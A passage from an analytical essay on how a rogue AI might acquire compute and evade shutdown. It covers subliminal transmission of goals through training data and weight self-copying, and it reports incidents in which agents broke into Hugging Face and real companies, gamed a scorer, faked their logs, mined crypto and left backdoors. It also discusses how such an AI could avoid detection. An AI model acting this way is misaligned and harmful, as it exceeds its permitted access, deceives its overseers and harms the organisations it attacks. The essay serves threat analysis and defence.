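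Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, could change what the open model tends to do by itself. The closed AI would only need to write the training material and get it to a machine with GPUs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did something similar in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They had Qwen3-32B write documents that presented a particular animal as people's favourite, then trained Pythia, a small model from a different family, on those documents. Pythia acquired the preference, and about 500 documents were enough for it to pass the preference on to another model. That much text would be far easier to smuggle out than five terabytes of weights.

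Tang and colleagues also tested whether a preference could pass through data that doesn't mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" on the numbers and checked whether it had become more likely to name that animal. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model.

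| How the two models were related | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So the preference could reach an unrelated model, but usually much more weakly. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found the same pattern with a larger teacher, although several preferences came through more strongly with more data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that traits pass more easily between related models because these models appear to represent a trait similarly inside, so data that pushes one towards the trait also pushes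 the other.

A rogue AI in charge of its own training run could state its goals openly, so it wouldn't need to hide them in numbers. Hidden transmission matters more when people choose the training data. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation, though several of them deny it. If a closed model had a harmful goal, distillation could pass traces of it to open models without anyone stealing its weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a student could pick up misalignment from its teacher even when a different model had written the training text, though the effect was strongest with text from the teacher's own family.

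The preferences that Tang and colleagues tested were also much simpler than a complicated goal pursued for years. They were mostly for animals, such as bears, but also for trees and colours, and most of the models had 160 million parameters. An AI that tried to transfer its real goals would face the same difficulty as human developers, because a model can give the right answers in tests and behave differently elsewhere.

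The new goals might not last, either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from a model's original training is much more durable. A rogue AI that kept fine-tuning its copies for new jobs could gradually erase the goals it had given them. Training a model from scratch would avoid this, but would take far more compute than an AI in hiding is likely to have.

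An AI that expected its developer to delete it tomorrow might accept a poor imitation of itself, since otherwise nothing of it would survive. If it had more time, it would have good reason to try to steal its own weights.

### When the AI is already open-weight

An AI whose weights are public avoids these problems because it can download itself, keep its full ability and run the same weights on any suitable machine it can rent. If its developer discovers that it is misaligned, a corrected version won't replace the copies that people have already downloaded. The AI still needs money and GPUs, and it has to compete with better closed models.

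In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a system copied itself to survive an upgrade. It ran on Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights were already on the internet, so shutting down one machine could not have destroyed the model.

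## Whether breaking in makes an AI faster or easier to stop

An AI that breaks into a data centre can start using the GPUs there within hours, without earning money first. Hacking might give an AI resources before anyone can react, or it might expose an AI that could have gone unnoticed as a paying customer.

Paying for computing power leaves traces too. A cloud provider has records of the account, payments and network traffic, usually stored where the customer can't edit them. If the AI owns the machines, their electricity use could also attract attention. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 of them use about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, more than a thousand American homes use. That would be normal for a data centre, but the power company might find it odd in an office building. If the AI spread the GPUs over 100 offices, each would need 14 kilowatts, about as much as six electric kettles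 running constantly.

The main difference between breaking in and buying resources is that the victim of a break-in immediately has a reason to investigate, while records of a purchase may go unread until the police ask for them. AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026, so there is now some evidence about how quickly victims notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve secret text called a flag. They ran in sandboxes but could reach a server that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined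 the attack.

On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in the package server and reached the internet. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands on those servers.

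According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and private data. OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't mention any agent copying its own weights.

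A victim can lock out an AI intruder without recognising it as an AI. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they got in. It had caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

But the attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was. This weakens the evidence from Hugging Face's lockout that a victim can stop a swarm in two days.

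OpenAI took longer to realise what its agents had done. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff investigated and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They decided the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and OpenAI finally discovered how much control they had.

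| Break-in | When it began | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, a day later | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, within about two days | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day | OpenAI began removing the agents' access on 20 July |
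| Three organisations that Claude models entered | April for the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | The test runs ended, in one case because the model stopped itself |

Break-ins ended fastest when staff took alerts seriously. The June alert came within a day, but the agents kept their access for another eight days.

The attack on Hugging Face was also very noisy. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agents worked fast, too. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, they had full control of an outside machine about an hour and a half after their first recorded action. The machine was a sandbox somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and the agents used it as a base for the attack.

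Steinhardt's physics model needs about 1,000 GPUs to do fifty years of work in a week, so even if it held stolen GPUs for only two days, it could do about fourteen years of work before the owner threw it out. But renting 1,000 H100s for two days would cost only about $142,000, at $2.95 an hour each. An AI with that much money could do the same work without a victim trying to stop it, and then keep going.

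### Break-ins that the victims missed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

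The models were looking for a flag hidden on another machine and had been wrongly told that this was an offline simulation. They got in by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

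In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used passwords from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email provider required a phone number. The model first tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. In this run, an agent without money found it easier to get malware onto 15 machines than to pay for a phone number, though with a funded wallet it might have had no trouble paying.

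An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without outside intervention after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise, but Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have.

The earliest of these break-ins went undiscovered for about three months. The break-ins were small, and the models didn't try to use the victims' computers for long, so there was less to notice than at Hugging Face. They show that a real organisation can miss an AI intruder that uses ordinary methods and then leaves, but not that an intruder could run a large model on the organisation's GPUs unnoticed for three months.

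The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of its cyber tests. When models in these tests tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project, they needed somebody outside to cooperate, which gave the target a chance to become suspicious before the break-in happened.

### Resources or a better score

The takeover scenarios assume that an AI seeks resources it can keep, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat.

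Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without breaking into Hugging Face.

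METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or passwords. The figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents' reasons and METR didn't have time to check its work carefully. Still, most of these agents apparently saw some use for more access, though they wanted it for the test.

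Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others learn about the scorer. They ended their runs early or risked breaking their own target programs. One agent with plenty of its budget left worked through the trade-off and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A wish to maximise its own score doesn't explain that behaviour well. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations.

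Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Several agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but it kept using its other stolen logins.

Even so, some of the access outlasted the agents that had obtained it. In June, one agent created a permanent user account on the package server. In July, agents left behind the material needed to forge an administrator's login. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material and regained control of the server. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents meant to help later ones. Still, an AI that breaks in can leave a way back for itself or another AI that may work even after the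 owner thinks the intruder has gone.

Anthropic says it saw no sign that its models had goals of their own, and it considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for a model that believed it was in a simulation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking after it recognised a real company, though in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation. When it published its account, it was arranging for METR to review the incidents.

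ROME, the agent that Alibaba-affiliated researchers were training, comes closest to seeking resources for later use. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME attempted to mine cryptocurrency, and quotes the researchers as saying that it acted "without any explicit instruction". The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says ROME diverted GPUs from its own training to do it.

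Mining turns compute into money, and making money was not part of ROME's training task. The agent would lose the coins when its training run ended unless it had left the wallet's key somewhere a later run could find it. The researchers called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools by itself, according to a summary of The Block's article. ROME may also have been imitating human hackers, who often mine coins on computers they have broken into. The case shows that training can produce an agent that takes compute for a purpose nobody gave it, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent planned to use the proceeds.

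ROME didn't hide its mining well, either. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged network traffic typical of mining. The firewall could apparently recognize this traffic because people had been mining cryptocurrency illicitly for years. The researchers first took the traffic for an ordinary security breach and later traced it to the model.

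### An AI that tried to stay hidden

It was fairly easy to find out what all these agents had been doing. OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasons for joining the attack, and their messages to each other stayed on the server, where investigators could read them. An AI attempting a takeover would be more likely to conceal its aims.

The agents did practise some of the necessary skills. They developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR warns that it might have missed better ones. The agents' deception was mostly aimed at the scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the inquiry he worked on with METR, Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated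 to deceive humans.

An AI that did want to deceive humans could avoid much of what gave these agents away, such as crashing a server by overusing it or sending tens of thousands of messages. It might enter through a weak password, as Claude did, and do very little for months.

An AI that limits its use of stolen GPUs to avoid detection loses the speed that made breaking in attractive. Heavier use draws more electricity and displaces more of the owner's work, which the owner could notice. An AI that takes a few idle hours each night might stay hidden, but it could rent that much compute cheaply. The case for hacking is strongest when the AI needs a lot of compute quickly and expects to finish before anybody can respond.

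The known incidents may also make detection look quicker than it usually is. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. If a more careful AI had broken in somewhere without leaving an obvious trace, nobody would have reported it. The three-month delay is therefore a better warning than the two-day one, though neither is an estimate of how long a hidden AI could go undetected.

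Investigating a swarm is difficult even with access to its records. METR's team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days at OpenAI. It used about $400,000 of computing and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect the other agents, but couldn't rule it out. METR and OpenAI agreed on the inquiry's seven questions, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report.

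If an AI ran its own weights on outside machines, investigators might have no transcripts. They would have to work from network traffic, payment records and whatever the AI left on its victims' computers. Records held by a cloud provider would be especially useful, because the AI couldn't rewrite them without breaking into the provider as well.

In some respects the incidents exaggerate the danger from the models people use every day. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and both companies say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. But the safeguards run on the developer's systems, so they would not affect an AI that had already copied its weights elsewhere.

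### Shutting down hijacked, rented and owned machines

OpenAI could end the attack by switching off the test because its agents were still running on its own computers, a great advantage over anyone who might have to stop a real takeover. Even so, the shutdown took several steps. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July, so evidently a company can lose track of what is running even when it owns all the machines.

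People have experience stopping botnets. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large criminal botnet, but its operators had it running again by November. In August 2023, the FBI took control of another botnet, Qakbot. The FBI found more than 700,000 infected computers and sent them a program that removed the malware.

Both operations worked by seizing the servers that sent the commands. They would also work against an AI that ran in one data centre and controlled hijacked devices from there. They would work less well if every hijacked machine held a complete copy of the AI, because no copy would need commands from elsewhere. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, posed a somewhat similar problem because its later versions could pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. Security researchers blocked the web addresses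 it used for instructions, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later because their owners hadn't cleaned them.

An AI that needs powerful GPUs would have more trouble keeping the machines it hijacks than one that can run on ordinary computers. The owner of an old office computer may never notice an infection, but a company that loses the use of a $200,000 server probably will. Hijacked GPU servers are also easier to clean than hijacked home computers because there are fewer of them and professionals look after them.

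A rented server is easier still to shut down, once somebody has worked out that the AI is using it. The provider knows which machine belongs to which account and can close it without the customer's help. In a similar case on 13 July, Hugging Face asked Modal to lock the agents out of the rented sandbox, which they had been using for about four days. The sandbox was hijacked as well as rented, since the customer who paid for it hadn't let the agents in, and they were removed only after a victim elsewhere complained.

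Renting makes an AI easier to switch off than breaking in does, but harder to find. In the Modal case, nobody would have complained to the provider if the AI had been the paying customer and hadn't attacked anyone. A provider rarely has grounds to inspect what a customer in good standing is running, and identity checks show only who opened the account, which may be a real person working for the AI. An AI with copies at many providers could also replace the ones it lost, as long as it started new copies faster than the providers closed the old ones.

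If an AI controls its own machines through a front company, there is no hosting provider that could close its account. The police would have to find the building and persuade a court to let them enter it, and the company's human owner could object. The electricity supplier or internet provider could cut the site off, but would also want a legal order. However, an AI that lost 20 GPUs in a raid would have to buy replacements and have them delivered and installed, while an AI that lost a hijacked server might break into another the same evening.

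| Where the AI runs | Who wants it gone | Who can switch it off | How easily it can come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked machines | The owners, once they notice | Each owner, or police if there is a central controller | Easily, if the same flaws remain or it left a way back in |
| Rented servers | Nobody, until it harms someone or stops paying | The cloud provider | Fairly easily, with money and a new account |
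| Its own hardware | Nobody, until it harms someone | Police with a court order, or the electricity and internet suppliers | Slowly, because it has to replace the machines |

An AI might break into a few machines to get started, move to rented servers as soon as it could pay for them, and keep a small reserve of machines in an office. Better security would make the break-in harder, but once the AI had moved to rented servers, defenders would need help from cloud providers more than from the owners of the hacked machines.

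If an AI had spread around the world, governments might have to consider much cruder ways to stop it. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined three: damaging electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI. He concluded that existing tools might not work against such an AI. The first two would also cut people off from the power, payments and communications they would need during the crisis. Closing a few rented accounts would do far less damage, but it would stop the AI only if those accounts still held every copy.
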